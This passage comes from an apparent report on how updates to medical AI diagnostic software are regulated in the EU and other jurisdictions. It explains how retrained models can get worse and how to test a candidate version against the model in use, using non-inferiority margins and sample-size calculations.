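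Neither test works well for software that depends on other software. In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk of dying or having major complications within 30 days of surgery. A second company's system monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sets looser alarm limits for those the first system rated low-risk. The first company then recalibrates its model on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and the scores become more accurate for elderly people. Because the scores now mean something different, the ward system may be working outside the range of inputs on which its maker validated it. It may miss patients who are deteriorating, although nobody has changed it and the update was probably lawful. To catch this problem, the first company's reviewers would have to know that another product uses their scores, which they could not learn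 by testing their own model's accuracy.

A similar problem arises when a company builds diagnostic software on another company's general-purpose AI model. Khan and Saeed (2026) note in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the supplier may retrain that model and change clinically relevant behaviour without the hospital doing anything. The company selling the diagnostic software needs a contract that requires the supplier to tell it about such changes. Otherwise, it may not be able to review them before they reach patients.

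### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, concerns people who use the system. It requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". In a hospital, the people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the software's limits, interpret its results correctly, disregard a result, and stop the system. The maker must also help them stay aware of the risk of trusting it too much.

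Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve a new version. It requires two people to confirm certain results, but only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A radiologist can comply fully with Article 14 by checking every scan the software flags, without knowing that the model has changed.

The duty to control new versions comes from Article 17, which requires the maker's quality system to include procedures for managing modifications and to set out the responsibilities of managers and staff. As in the United States, a company could meet this requirement with a thorough release review or with a form signed by one engineer.

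Reviewers can still check an update against the human oversight requirement in Article 14. If the current model marks the suspected bleed on the scan and the candidate returns only a score, radiologists will find it harder to judge when the software is wrong. The candidate might then fail the requirement even if it is more accurate, and such a change, if unplanned, could be a substantial modification. People who monitor the software in use may also notice a bad update, but only after it has reached patients.

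### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Until then, the MDR governs whether an update to diagnostic software needs a new assessment.

The Omnibus also allows the Commission to reduce the overlap between the two laws. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that specify which AI Act requirements may be limited because device law already gives equal or better protection. The limits must not lower the overall level of protection, and either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act. Makers do not yet know exactly what their duties will be, although they know when those duties begin.

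The Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include human oversight and quality management. Article 43, which requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, is not among them. The test for updates should therefore remain, but it may apply to fewer changes. For instance, if the Commission stopped applying the AI Act's accuracy requirement to devices, a change in accuracy would presumably no longer affect compliance with the Act, and only the MDR would cover it.

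If a maker lawfully puts a model of its software on the market before 2 August 2028, the high-risk duties apply only once the maker makes a significant change to the design. Another of the Act's recitals equates such a change with a substantial modification. This is a problem for older products, because they never had an AI Act assessment that could have covered planned changes. The Omnibus does not settle whether a plan that a notified body examined under the MDR could serve instead.

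For a company in that position, retraining the model in September 2028 could bring a whole set of new duties, while leaving it alone would bring none. This gives the company a reason not to retrain, even if the model is losing accuracy through drift. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them. This may include software for some public hospitals, depending on whether they count as public authorities.

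### The proposal to add change control plans to device law

In December 2025, the Commission proposed adding PCCPs to the MDR, where they would work much as they do in the United States. The proposal has not become law. Freyer and colleagues report that, as of 26 August 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee had a draft report with amendments. They expect adoption in 2027 or 2028, but say the proposal could be delayed or fail.

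Other parts of the proposal would affect who examines an update. The Commission wanted to move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties would not apply to them directly. Updates would then have been assessed only under the MDR. In the Omnibus, the Parliament and Council moved machinery but not medical devices, although they could reconsider this in the device reform.

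The Commission would also make Class I the default for medical software, and a notified body would not have to review Class I products or their updates. Freyer and colleagues expect few products to benefit, because software that informs decisions would still be in Class IIa, even in non-serious situations.

The proposed changes for hospitals could matter more. A hospital that builds its own diagnostic software already needs no notified body assessment, provided no equivalent product is on the market. Under the proposal, it could pass the software to other hospitals in the interests of patient health, and could keep using it for ten years after a commercial equivalent appeared. Freyer and colleagues point out that any medical device is meant to serve patient health, so the condition for passing it on excludes very little. They also warn that companies might supply software through a hospital's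 quality system to avoid an assessment of their own. A model could then be used in several hospitals and retrained for years without an outside body examining any version.

### Whether plans should cover only foreseeable changes

Freyer and colleagues welcome predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) but think they solve only part of the problem. A maker can list only the changes it anticipates when it submits the device, and it often can't anticipate how innovative AI will change. Based on experience in the United States, they also think a plan gives a maker only as much freedom as the regulator will accept. They see a basic conflict between rules for finished products and systems that their developers intend to keep changing. One of the five authors works for Philips, which makes medical devices, though the group also includes academic researchers and a lawyer.

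The argument for keeping the limit is that a plan is worth approving only if someone can judge it beforehand. When the brain-bleed company lists new scanners, an assessor can ask whether the test scans will come from those scanners and whether a loss of three percentage points is tolerable. If the software could instead learn anything useful from hospitals' feedback, it might begin to flag small strokes after a year, and nobody would have chosen test cases for strokes or decided how many it could acceptably miss. An assessor who approved such an open-ended plan would in effect be approving the company, because the changes would not yet be known.

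The limit is also less strict than it sounds, because a maker can plan a remedy for a problem without foreseeing its cause. For example, a plan could allow retraining whenever sensitivity falls by a set amount, which would cover a drop caused by an unexpected scanner update. The plan would not cover new diseases, new kinds of patient or new types of input. Independent assessment is most useful for those changes, and speeding it up would address the delay better than loosening the plan.

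The objection is stronger for some newer systems. Freyer and colleagues mention AI agents that consult databases such as PubMed, an index of medical research that grows daily. The advice from such a system can change without a release from its maker, so there may be no candidate model to review. A list of planned model updates does not cover such changes, and the proposal has no other rule for them.

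### The joint principles, the United Kingdom and Canada

The limit to foreseeable changes is also the position that regulators in three countries reached together. In October 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published five guiding principles for PCCPs:

- **Focused and bounded:** the plan describes specific changes, all within the device's original intended use.
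- **Risk-based:** the maker considers the risks of each change and of all the changes together.
- **Evidence-based:** the maker shows that the benefits outweigh the risks, using suitable measures of performance.
- **Transparent:** users and patients get clear information about the plan and about how the device performs.
- **Total product lifecycle:** the maker continues to monitor the device and manage its risks after release.

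The principles are not binding, and none covers who should approve a new version. They mainly help a company that sells in several countries write one plan that all three regulators will recognise, though each regulator applies its own law.

Great Britain regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which implement older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's MDR. In Great Britain, approved bodies do the work of notified bodies, and makers must tell them about substantial changes. The 2002 regulations place some diagnostic software in Class I, where the maker itself declares that the product meets the law and no approved body examines updates. In 2022 the government announced plans to move much of this software into higher classes and to provide for PCCPs. Great Britain also accepts many CE-marked devices and relies on the EU notified body's decisions about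 their updates.

Health Canada itself licenses devices in Classes II to IV. The maker of a Class III or IV device needs an amended licence before making a significant change, which is one that could reasonably be expected to affect safety or effectiveness. A Class II licence mainly needs amending when the maker changes the medical conditions or uses for which it sells the device, so retraining for the same use may not require an amendment. Under guidance on machine-learning devices published in February 2025, Health Canada accepts optional predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Once it has authorised a plan, the maker can carry out the changes in that plan without amending the licence.

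### Japan and China

Japan put change plans into law before the United States did. An amendment to its law on medicines and devices, in force since September 2020, created a system called IDATEN, short for Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice. The maker submits a plan for future improvements, and the regulator confirms it. The maker then notifies the regulator before releasing each planned improvement, instead of applying for a new approval. In the United States, the maker can generally record a planned change and release it without notifying the regulator first.

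In its 2022 guideline on AI devices, China's device regulator distinguishes changes to the algorithm, which normally count as major, from "data-driven" updates, in which the maker retrains the same algorithm on more data. A data-driven update is major only if the model's performance differs to a statistically significant degree from that of the last registered version. A major update requires a change to the registration.

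Comparing each version with the registered one guards against gradual losses in performance, as the FDA's comparison with the original device does. But statistical significance is a weak criterion for deciding when a maker must return to the regulator, because it depends on the number of test cases. A model's sensitivity could fall by several percentage points without the difference being significant if the test included only 50 diseased patients, while even a trivial improvement could be significant if it included 50,000.

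Makers in all these places also approve changes internally under quality-system rules similar to ISO 13485. The table therefore lists only approval from outside the company.

| Rules | Who outside the company must approve | What the maker can plan in advance | What triggers reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, MDR | Notified body, for significant changes | No provision in the law yet; non-binding guidance accepts assessed plans | A change that could affect safety, performance or conditions of use |
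| EU, AI Act (from August 2028) | Notified body, for substantial modifications | Changes assessed at the outset and documented | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose |
| Great Britain | Approved body, for substantial changes outside Class I | No provision in the 2002 regulations | A substantial change to the design or quality system |
| Canada | Health Canada | Changes in an authorised PCCP | Class III and IV: a significant change; Class II: mainly a new use |
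| Japan | Regulator confirms the plan, then receives notice of each change | Improvements in a confirmed plan | A change outside the plan that needs approval |
| China | Device regulator, for major updates | No equivalent plan in the 2022 guideline | Usually a changed algorithm, or a significant difference in performance after retraining |

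## How a retrained model can become worse

A candidate model may do worse than the current model because its training data contained wrong diagnoses or the wrong mix of patients. Training can also erase an ability the current model had, and the candidate's scores may no longer suit the thresholds and scanners hospitals use. A single accuracy figure can hide any of these faults, so reviewers need a different measurement for each.

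### Wrong and late diagnoses

When a sick patient is recorded as healthy, the retrained model learns to give similar patients lower scores. Random recording errors mostly add noise, but errors that follow a pattern are worse because the model learns the pattern.

In tuberculosis (TB) screening, software scores a chest X-ray, and people who score above the threshold give sputum for a laboratory test. The test result usually becomes the recorded diagnosis. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of people who lived with a TB patient, in which a single routine sputum test found only 7 of 23 existing cases. Among people with a high software score and a negative first test, more than 30% were later diagnosed with TB after more thorough testing or follow-up. If a developer retrained the software on the first test results, the candidate model would learn to lower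 scores that had been right.

In breast screening, labels collected too early can be wrong because some cancers are diagnosed later. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 117,709 mammography examinations from Norway's national programme, which included 937 cancers. Radiologists found 737 of these at screening. Doctors diagnosed the other 200, called interval cancers, in the two years after screening. A developer that collected its labels straight after screening would record more than a fifth of the cancer cases as healthy. Some of those labels would do little harm, because many interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier mammogram. But earlier research suggests that radiologists could have caught 20–30% of interval cancers at screening.

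Reviewers need to test the candidate on cases whose diagnoses are backed by stronger evidence than a single sputum test, such as repeated tests or two years of follow-up. If the candidate has learned to clear the patients whom a single test misses, it will still score well on cases labelled by single tests, so those cases will not reveal the problem. Reviewers can also ask experts to recheck a random sample of the new training labels.

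The standard used to judge the software can change which product looks best. In a study of migrants that Chen and colleagues cite, Lunit's chest X-ray software ranked first when judged against laboratory tests, but CAD4TB, from the Dutch company Delft Imaging, ranked first when judged against experts' readings of the X-rays.

### New cases from the wrong mix of patients

The hospitals that send data to a developer may be larger, have newer scanners or treat sicker patients than the other hospitals that use the software. Retraining then fits the model to their patients and makes it less accurate for patients elsewhere.

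An ordinary batch of X-rays can be lopsided. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested software on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. Two thirds were men, four fifths were at least 55, and only five reported having HIV. Retraining a model on a similar batch would give it almost no examples of TB in people with HIV, in whom the disease often looks less typical on an X-ray. In a pooled analysis that Chen and colleagues describe, older versions of CAD4TB and a third product, qXR, already had a sensitivity about 13 percentage points lower in people with HIV, after adjustment for other differences.

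The care setting also matters. Among hospital inpatients in Lima, qXR flagged about 91% of people with TB but correctly ruled out TB in only 32–44% of those without it, probably because inpatients have many other lung problems. A batch from walk-in clinics would contain few of those problems.

To catch this failure, reviewers can compare the new batch with the patients the software serves, by age, sex, other diseases and scanner, then check accuracy at each site. Testing on cases held back from the new batch is a poor substitute, because those cases share its peculiarities. In one early study in the same review, a model had an AUC of 0.85 on test cases from its own source and 0.71 on cases from elsewhere.

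### Loss of earlier skills

Retraining a model on new patients changes settings that it also uses for every other kind of case, so it can undo what the model learned from old patients. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The risk is greatest when a developer has to continue training without the old cases. Forgetting may explain why Wu and colleagues' collapsed-lung models lost accuracy at their original hospitals after retraining for new ones.

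The most direct way to measure what retraining has made worse is to count the cases that the current model gets right and the candidate gets wrong. Comparing the two models' total correct answers is not enough, because the candidate's new successes can outnumber its new errors. To make the count, the developer has to keep test cases for every disease, scanner and type of patient the current model already handles.

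In the Norwegian comparison, Larsen and colleagues ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial product that scores each examination from 1 to 10, on the same mammograms. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found, the newer version raised 58 to the top score of 10 but lowered 11 that the older version had scored 10. Both radiologists had independently recorded at least intermediate suspicion for three of those 11. Ten of the 11 were invasive, and six of those ten were grade 3, the most aggressive grade, compared with about a quarter of invasive cancers overall.

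Eleven cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the developer had also changed the model's design, so forgetting is not clearly the cause. Still, reviewers who saw only the net gain of 47 detected cancers would have had no reason to examine the 11 cases.

One update to the Moscow mammography software also made it worse on some measures. From version 0.17.0 to 0.18.0, sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.85 and AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.91, while specificity rose from 0.78 to 0.93. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of them with the disease, the new version would find seven fewer sick people and raise 135 fewer false alarms, which many doctors might accept. The test set included only 100 women, so part of the change may be due to chance.

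Vasilev and colleagues summarise the project by comparing version 0.18.0 with the first version, 0.14.0, and every measure improves. The loss of sensitivity appears only when 0.18.0 is compared with the version immediately before it. A series of small losses like this can lead to bio-creep, a slow decline in performance over many approved updates.

### Harm to one group of patients

Suppose the hospitals using a TB product see 1,000 people with the disease, 50 of whom also have HIV. A candidate finds 19 more cases among the 950 without HIV and ten fewer among the 50 with it. Overall sensitivity rises by almost one percentage point, but sensitivity for people with HIV falls by 20 points.

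Reviewers therefore need both versions' sensitivity and specificity for each group, because the current model may already perform poorly for some groups. In South Africa, version 3 of qXR cleared 87.3% of TB-free people with no history of the disease but only 37.3% of those who had had it before, according to a study that Chen and colleagues cite. Old scars can look like active TB. If a candidate produced the same figures, the gap would be a serious problem, but the update would not have caused it.

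Small groups make it hard to tell whether an update has made a model worse for some patients. Codlin and colleagues divided their 2,708 people by age, sex and previous TB and compared two versions of Lunit's software in each of the eight groups. The AUC rose significantly only in older men who had previously had TB, from 0.63 to 0.72. In younger women with previous TB it fell from 0.90 to 0.81, but only three of the 54 women in that group had TB, and the confidence interval for the newer version ran from 0.51 (near guesswork) to 1.00 (perfect ranking). With so few cases, reviewers can't tell whether the update harmed these women. They have to find more cases or release the update without knowing.

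Even the improvement in older men may be overstated, because some of the "TB" that the newer version recognised may have been old disease. The laboratory test can stay positive for years after successful treatment, and Codlin and colleagues did not know when these men had been ill.

### A shifted score scale

Retraining diagnostic software can raise or lower all its scores without changing the AUC much. A score of 40, which need not mean a 40% chance of disease, can then indicate a different risk than it did before. A hospital that keeps its old threshold after such a shift gets different results for the same kind of patient.

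Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran three successive versions of CAD4TB on X-rays from 9,912 people in a rural part of KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. They had sputum results for 4,976 of these people, 99 of whom had TB. The AUCs of the three versions did not differ significantly. The table shows the results each version would have given at a threshold of 40 on the product's 100-point scale.

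| CAD4TB version | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | TB cases missed, out of 99 | Share of all participants sent for sputum testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 79.8% | 57.4% | 20 | 27.0% |
| 6 | 0.79 | 88.9% | 33.3% | 11 | 45.9% |
| 7 | 0.80 | 66.7% | 84.6% | 33 | 10.3% |

A screening programme that moved from version 6 to version 7 without changing its threshold would have missed three times as many people with TB. It would also have cut its laboratory testing by more than three quarters, which a manager could easily have mistaken for an improvement. To get close to a senior radiologist's sensitivity of 80.8%, the programme would have needed thresholds of 40, 47 and 20 for the three versions.

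Lunit's scores shifted in the opposite direction, with the median in Ho Chi Minh City rising from 0.35 with version 3.1 to 0.61 with version 3.9. At a threshold of 0.217, the update raised sensitivity from 90.4% to 96.4% but lowered specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%. The newer version would have sent 36.4% more people for laboratory tests and found 6.7% more TB.

The retrained version required 570 extra tests to find 17 extra cases, or about 34 tests per extra case. The older version needed about six tests for each case it found. A well-funded programme might still want to pay for the extra tests, but it should make that choice deliberately. A laboratory already at capacity could not have run them.

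Codlin and colleagues then raised the newer version's threshold to 0.480, which brought sensitivity back to 90.4%. Specificity recovered to 43.2%, and the number of tests was only 4.1% higher than with the older version, which was not a statistically significant difference. Most of the harm therefore came from keeping the old threshold, but correcting it also removed most of the benefit. The newer version's AUC was significantly higher (0.78 against 0.76), but the gain lay mainly where sensitivity was between 25% and 75%, a range in which no TB screening programme would choose to work.

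A developer can expose a shifted scale by measuring sensitivity and specificity at the thresholds customers already use. Testing each version only at its own best threshold will miss the problem. The developer can also check for a shift without any diagnoses, by running the old and new versions on a few thousand recent scans and comparing the distributions of scores and the share of patients above the threshold. In KwaZulu-Natal, the median scores for the three versions were 28, 35 and 11, a change that was detectable without sputum tests.

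Developers can convert the candidate's scores to the old scale before release. The AUC stays the same if the conversion keeps patients in the same order. If developers don't convert the scores, they have to rely on customers to reset their thresholds. Each screening programme chooses its own threshold for CAD4TB, and finding a good one can require a local pilot study. According to Fehr and colleagues, makers treated the changes between versions as proprietary and did not tell users about them, so a programme could not know whether an update had changed the model or merely made it faster.

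### New imaging equipment

A hospital can cause the same kind of shift by changing its own machines. The tripled recall rate described earlier, under drift, came from the breast-screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland. In a study published in 2023, researchers ran a commercial model called Mia on 55,916 examinations from 2016 to 2019.

At the developer's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. This unexpected gap was unrelated to the software upgrade on the mammography machines. The developer had not previously evaluated Mia on images from that model of machine. After it used some of the local data to set a new threshold, the jump in recalls following the upgrade became visible. Mia's monthly recall rate was 8–13% while the machines ran their old software and 24–39% after the upgrade.

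The evidence that the upgrade raised Mia's recall rate is strong. The service upgraded four machines on different dates, and Mia's rate rose on each one after its upgrade, while the radiologists' recall rates stayed in much the same range. With separate thresholds of about 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it, Mia's overall recall rate fell to 13.0%, and Mia would still have flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening.

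This complicates a release review, because the images in a reference test set may predate an upgrade hospitals have since installed. The candidate could pass the test on the old images but flag far too many people on the new ones. A hospital that upgrades its machines in the same week it receives a new model may also blame the wrong change. Breaking down the share of flagged patients by machine, software version and date would separate the effects of the two changes, and image files normally record all three details. In Grampian, the researchers found the cause by reading the information stored with the images.

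A test set may also leave out some equipment. The accuracy tests in Moscow used images from three manufacturers' machines, but the service received images from ten. In most of the service's technical faults, the software analysed only some of an examination's four standard images, so even an accurate model would miss a cancer visible only on the others. Vasilev and colleagues traced these faults to badly configured machines, technicians' mistakes, problems with the image archive and errors by the developer.

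A similar problem arises in pathology when laboratories change the stains or scanners they use for tissue slides. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends assessing the impact of such changes, and treats retraining as an option only after people have investigated the cause. Investigating first is sensible because retraining on images from a machine with the wrong settings would adjust every hospital's model to fit that machine's fault.

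### When the software changes the outcomes

Once a model is in use, it affects what happens to patients, and their records become its next training data. The resulting distortion is clearest in software that predicts something treatment can prevent, such as sepsis.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis unless treated early. The current model flags 80 of the 100, along with 90 patients who were never in danger. Doctors give antibiotics to everyone it flags, which prevents sepsis in 40 of the 80. Those 40 patients appear in the records as false alarms. The records now contain only 60 cases of sepsis, of which the model flagged 40, so its sensitivity appears to be 67%, although it was really 80%.

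The developer then retrains the model on these records. Suppose the 40 patients had milder signs than the others. The retrained model learns to treat mild signs as harmless and stops flagging 30 of the 40.

| | Current model | Candidate model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity according to the records | 67% (40 of 60) | 67% (40 of 60) |
| Specificity according to the records | 86% (810 of 940) | 89% (840 of 940) |
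| True sensitivity, without treatment | 80% (80 of 100) | 50% (50 of 100) |

In the test results, the candidate finds the same number of cases with fewer false alarms, but if hospitals installed it, 30 more patients would get no early warning. A larger test set would not help, since every additional record would have the same flaw.

The developer can test both versions on records from before the software came into use, though those records become less relevant each year. It can also record which patients received treatment because of an alert, so that reviewers do not automatically count those alerts as false alarms. Withholding alerts from a random sample of patients would give the clearest evidence, but it is hard to justify when the alerts may save lives.

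Software that detects a disease already present is less affected by this, because treating TB in June does not change what an X-ray showed in May. But it does affect who gets tested. If only the people it flags have a sputum test, the records will contain almost none of the cases it missed, and its sensitivity will seem close to perfect. Chen and colleagues describe a project in the Philippines in which raising the threshold for qXR appeared to increase the share of missed cases from 4.4% to 10.0%. Most people the software cleared had never had a laboratory test, so the real figures could be higher.

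The same gap affects comparisons between versions. In KwaZulu-Natal, people gave sputum if they had symptoms or if version 5 of CAD4TB scored their X-ray above 25. Among people with sputum results, version 5 at a threshold of 40 and version 7 at a threshold of 20 had identical sensitivity and almost identical specificity. Yet version 7 would have sent 33.5% of all participants for testing, compared with 27.0% for version 5. Nearly all the extra referrals must therefore have been people without a sputum result. They could have been false alarms or people with TB that version 5 missed, but without results the comparison could not credit version 7 with finding any such cases.

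Chen and colleagues recommend testing everyone during validation, or testing a random sample of the people the software cleared and weighting the results to represent the rest. Either method costs more than using the records a hospital already has, but it supplies the missing cases.

### Updates that helped

Some updates bring large improvements. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, tested two versions each of CAD4TB and qXR on 12,890 X-rays from TB centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The developers had no part in the study and no access to the images. The AUC for CAD4TB rose from 0.823 in version 6 to 0.903 in version 7. At 90% sensitivity, its specificity rose from 61.4% to 72.8%, which would spare about 11 in every 100 people without TB an unnecessary test. Specificity for qXR rose from 66.8% in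 version 2 to 74.2% in version 3.

Both newer versions did better in every patient group, whether divided by age, sex, previous TB or source of referral. They also met the World Health Organization's target of at least 90% sensitivity with at least 70% specificity, which the older versions had not. The threshold that gave 90% sensitivity moved from 62 to 50 for CAD4TB but only from 61 to 60 for qXR, so retraining does not have to shift the scoring scale much.

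The CAD4TB update that helped so much in Dhaka made almost no difference in KwaZulu-Natal, where the AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.80. Differences between the patients probably explain much of this. Everyone in the Dhaka study had symptoms, whereas the researchers in KwaZulu-Natal screened the general population. A senior radiologist read the X-rays of 19 of the 99 people with TB there as normal, and better software can't recognise disease that an X-ray doesn't show. With only 99 cases, Fehr and colleagues could also have missed a small improvement, though an increase as large as the one in Dhaka would have been hard to miss. An average gain in a developer's own tests is therefore weak evidence of how much a particular hospital will benefit.

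The Norwegian study of Transpara is the largest of these comparisons, and its results are mixed:

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening that scored 10 | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers that scored 10 | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| Women recalled by radiologists but free of cancer who scored 10 | 774 of 3,071 (25.2%) | 963 of 3,071 (31.4%) |
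| All examinations that scored 10 | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |

The first row shows a real improvement, which would matter in a programme that lets the software decide which mammograms a second radiologist reads. But two radiologists working without the software had already found all 737 of those cancers. The newer version did no better on the interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found. It moved 23 of them into the top score category and 24 out of it. It also gave the top score to more women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the net benefit in practice is still unknown, which seems right, since nobody has measured how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

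Researchers in Britain have checked an update using PERFORMS, a test of difficult mammograms with known outcomes that breast-screening readers in the National Health Service take regularly. A 2025 study ran two consecutive versions of Lunit's mammography software on 600 of these cases. The older version had an AUC of 0.93 and a specificity of 87.4%, and the newer one had an AUC of 0.94 and a specificity of 88.2%. Neither the AUC nor the sensitivity differed significantly between versions. The newer version's sensitivity was 88.7%, compared with 83.2% for the human readers.

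Testing every version on the same mammograms is quick because the diagnoses are already known. The test provides better evidence that the update did no great harm than that it helped. However, the human results date from 2012 to 2023, and mammograms from those years can't show how a model will handle images from a newly installed machine.

Developers' own tests often lack this common basis. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market*, a 2023 review of products cleared in the United States, lists the tests behind successive versions. Radiologists had a lower AUC with Transpara 1.6 (0.863) than with version 1.3 (0.88), but the tests involved different groups of radiologists, and the group using 1.6 also did worse without the software (0.833 compared with 0.86). The improvement from using the software was slightly greater with version 1.6. For version 1.7, the older of the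 two in the Norwegian study, the review gives neither the number of test cases nor any measure of accuracy.

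## Testing a candidate model against the model in use

Release reviewers need to know whether the candidate model is worse than the current one, and by how much. The developer runs both models on the same reference test set and compares the results using rules it wrote beforehand.

A single comparison between the candidate model and the model in use works well if the cases are fresh and enough of the patients have the disease. Comparisons become less reliable when the developer picks the best of many candidates on the same cases, reuses the test set for successive updates, or compares each version only with the previous one.

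### Paired comparison and the non-inferiority margin

In a paired comparison, both versions analyse the same patients. The table gives invented results for 250 people with a disease.

| | Candidate finds the disease | Candidate misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Current model finds the disease | 200 | 14 |
| Current model misses it | 11 | 25 |

The current model found 214 of the 250 cases (85.6%) and the candidate found 211 (84.4%). The whole difference comes from the 25 cases on which the models disagreed, because the other 225 count equally for both. Some researchers therefore propose paying experts to diagnose only the disagreement cases. If the developer had tested the models on different patients, one might have looked better only because its patients were easier to diagnose.

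The candidate's sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points lower, but a different sample of 250 patients could have produced a small gain or a larger loss, so the developer calculates how large the true loss could plausibly be. The standard error, which measures how much the result varies by chance, is about 2.0 points. The one-sided 95% limit is 1.645 standard errors below the observed result, which is a loss of 4.5 points.

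The developer compares this limit with the non-inferiority margin. If the margin is five points, the candidate passes even though it found three fewer patients. With a net loss of five patients instead of three, the limit would be 5.3 points and the candidate would fail.

A test for a significant difference, the criterion in China's guideline, would be a poor substitute for a non-inferiority test because it can miss a large loss in performance when there are few diseased cases. A non-inferiority test requires the developer to rule out a loss larger than the margin, so a model tested on too few cases normally fails.

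The developer must choose the margin before seeing the results, since someone who has seen a limit of 4.5 points can decide that five is acceptable. The choice depends partly on the disease. Losing five points of sensitivity means missing five more people in every 100 with the disease, which might be tolerable for a slow-growing condition that doctors will check again next year, but hardly for a brain bleed. Specificity needs its own margin and its own test on healthy patients. Both tests should use the thresholds that hospitals have set, since retraining may have shifted the model's scores.

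### How many diseased cases the test needs

The required number of cases can be calculated from a score for each diseased case: +1 if only the candidate model finds the disease, −1 if only the current model finds it, and 0 if the two agree. The average score is the candidate's sensitivity minus the current model's.

Suppose the versions are equally sensitive and disagree on a share *d* of diseased cases. The scores then average zero in the long run, and their variance is *d*, because the squared score is 1 for every disagreement and 0 for every agreement. The standard error of the average over *n* cases is √(*d*/*n*).

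The candidate passes if its result, minus z_alpha standard errors, is still above −*m*, where *m* is the margin. Setting z_alpha at 1.645 means that a candidate whose true loss equals the margin has only a 5% chance of passing. The developer also wants an equally good candidate to pass most of the time. For an 80% chance, the pass mark must lie 0.84 standard errors below zero, and this second number is z_beta. The margin has to cover both distances:

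*m* = (z_alpha + z_beta) × √(*d*/*n*)

Rearranging gives the number of diseased cases:

*n* = (z_alpha + z_beta)² × *d* / *m*²

With 10% disagreement and a five-point margin, the comparison requires 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.0025, or about 247, diseased cases. If 1% of the people screened have the disease, the developer would have to screen about 24,700 people to find them. Testing the two versions on separate groups of patients would require about 630 diseased cases for each version, assuming a sensitivity of 85%.

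| Margin | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 31 | 62 | 124 |
| 5 points | 124 | 247 | 495 |
| 3 points | 343 | 687 | 1,374 |
| 1 point | 3,091 | 6,183 | 12,365 |

The margin has the largest effect on the number of cases needed because the formula squares it, so halving the margin quadruples that number. The three-point margin for the hypothetical brain-bleed software would require 687 patients with bleeds. The smallest numbers in the table are rough because the formula uses an approximation that works poorly when there are only a few disagreements.

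Ten per cent is a realistic disagreement rate. In the Norwegian comparison of two Transpara versions, 69 of the 737 cancers found at screening (9.4%) moved into or out of the top score category. Among interval cancers, 47 of 200 (23.5%) did. A five-point test on interval cancers alone would therefore need about 580 of them, almost three times the number in the study.

Developers can avoid screening thousands of people by taking confirmed cases from hospital archives. Testers in Moscow did this, drawing half their test set from women with suspicious findings. Archived cases are cheaper, but they may be easier to diagnose than cases found in a screening programme, and they may come from older machines.

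Even with 247 diseased cases, one in five candidates that are as good as the model in use fails the test. A candidate that is truly two percentage points less sensitive passes about 44% of the time, which is acceptable because two points is within the margin. Reviewers who would object to a two-point loss need a smaller margin and many more patients.

### Subgroup checks

Reviewers also need results for separate groups of patients, and the same five-point test requires 247 diseased cases in each group. If a group makes up 5% of the people screened and 1% of its members have the disease, finding 247 cases in that group would mean screening about 494,000 people.

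Few of the studies described so far have close to enough positive cases. The Norwegian study, with 937 cancers, could support three equal subgroups. The study of CAD4TB in KwaZulu-Natal had 99 people with TB, and the Moscow test set had 50 women with suspicious findings, so neither could support a test with a five-point margin even with all patients pooled. The next table rearranges the formula to give the smallest margin that a subgroup can support at 10% disagreement.

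| Diseased cases in the subgroup | Smallest workable margin |
|---|---|
| 500 | 3.5 points |
| 247 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 7.9 points |
| 50 | 11.1 points |
| 25 | 15.7 points |

Testing more groups also makes an equally good candidate more likely to fail. Suppose a developer divides the patients into eight groups, as Codlin and colleagues did, and manages to find 247 diseased cases for each. A candidate as good as the model in use has an 80% chance of passing in any one group but only a 17% chance of passing in all eight. The developer could instead reject the candidate only if some group shows a statistically significant loss. At the 5% level, a harmless candidate would then have a 34% chance of failing in at least one group, and the tests would usually miss real harm in small groups.

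A workable compromise is for the developer to name in advance the few groups in which harm is most plausible, such as people with HIV in the case of TB software, and collect extra cases from them. For the remaining groups, the developer can report the number of cases and the confidence interval without drawing a conclusion from them.

### Choosing and judging an update on the same cases

The calculations so far assume that the developer chose one candidate before testing it. But a team may try many training settings and thresholds and put forward the version with the best score. If the team evaluates that version on the same cases it used for the selection, the result will overstate how well the version performs on new cases.

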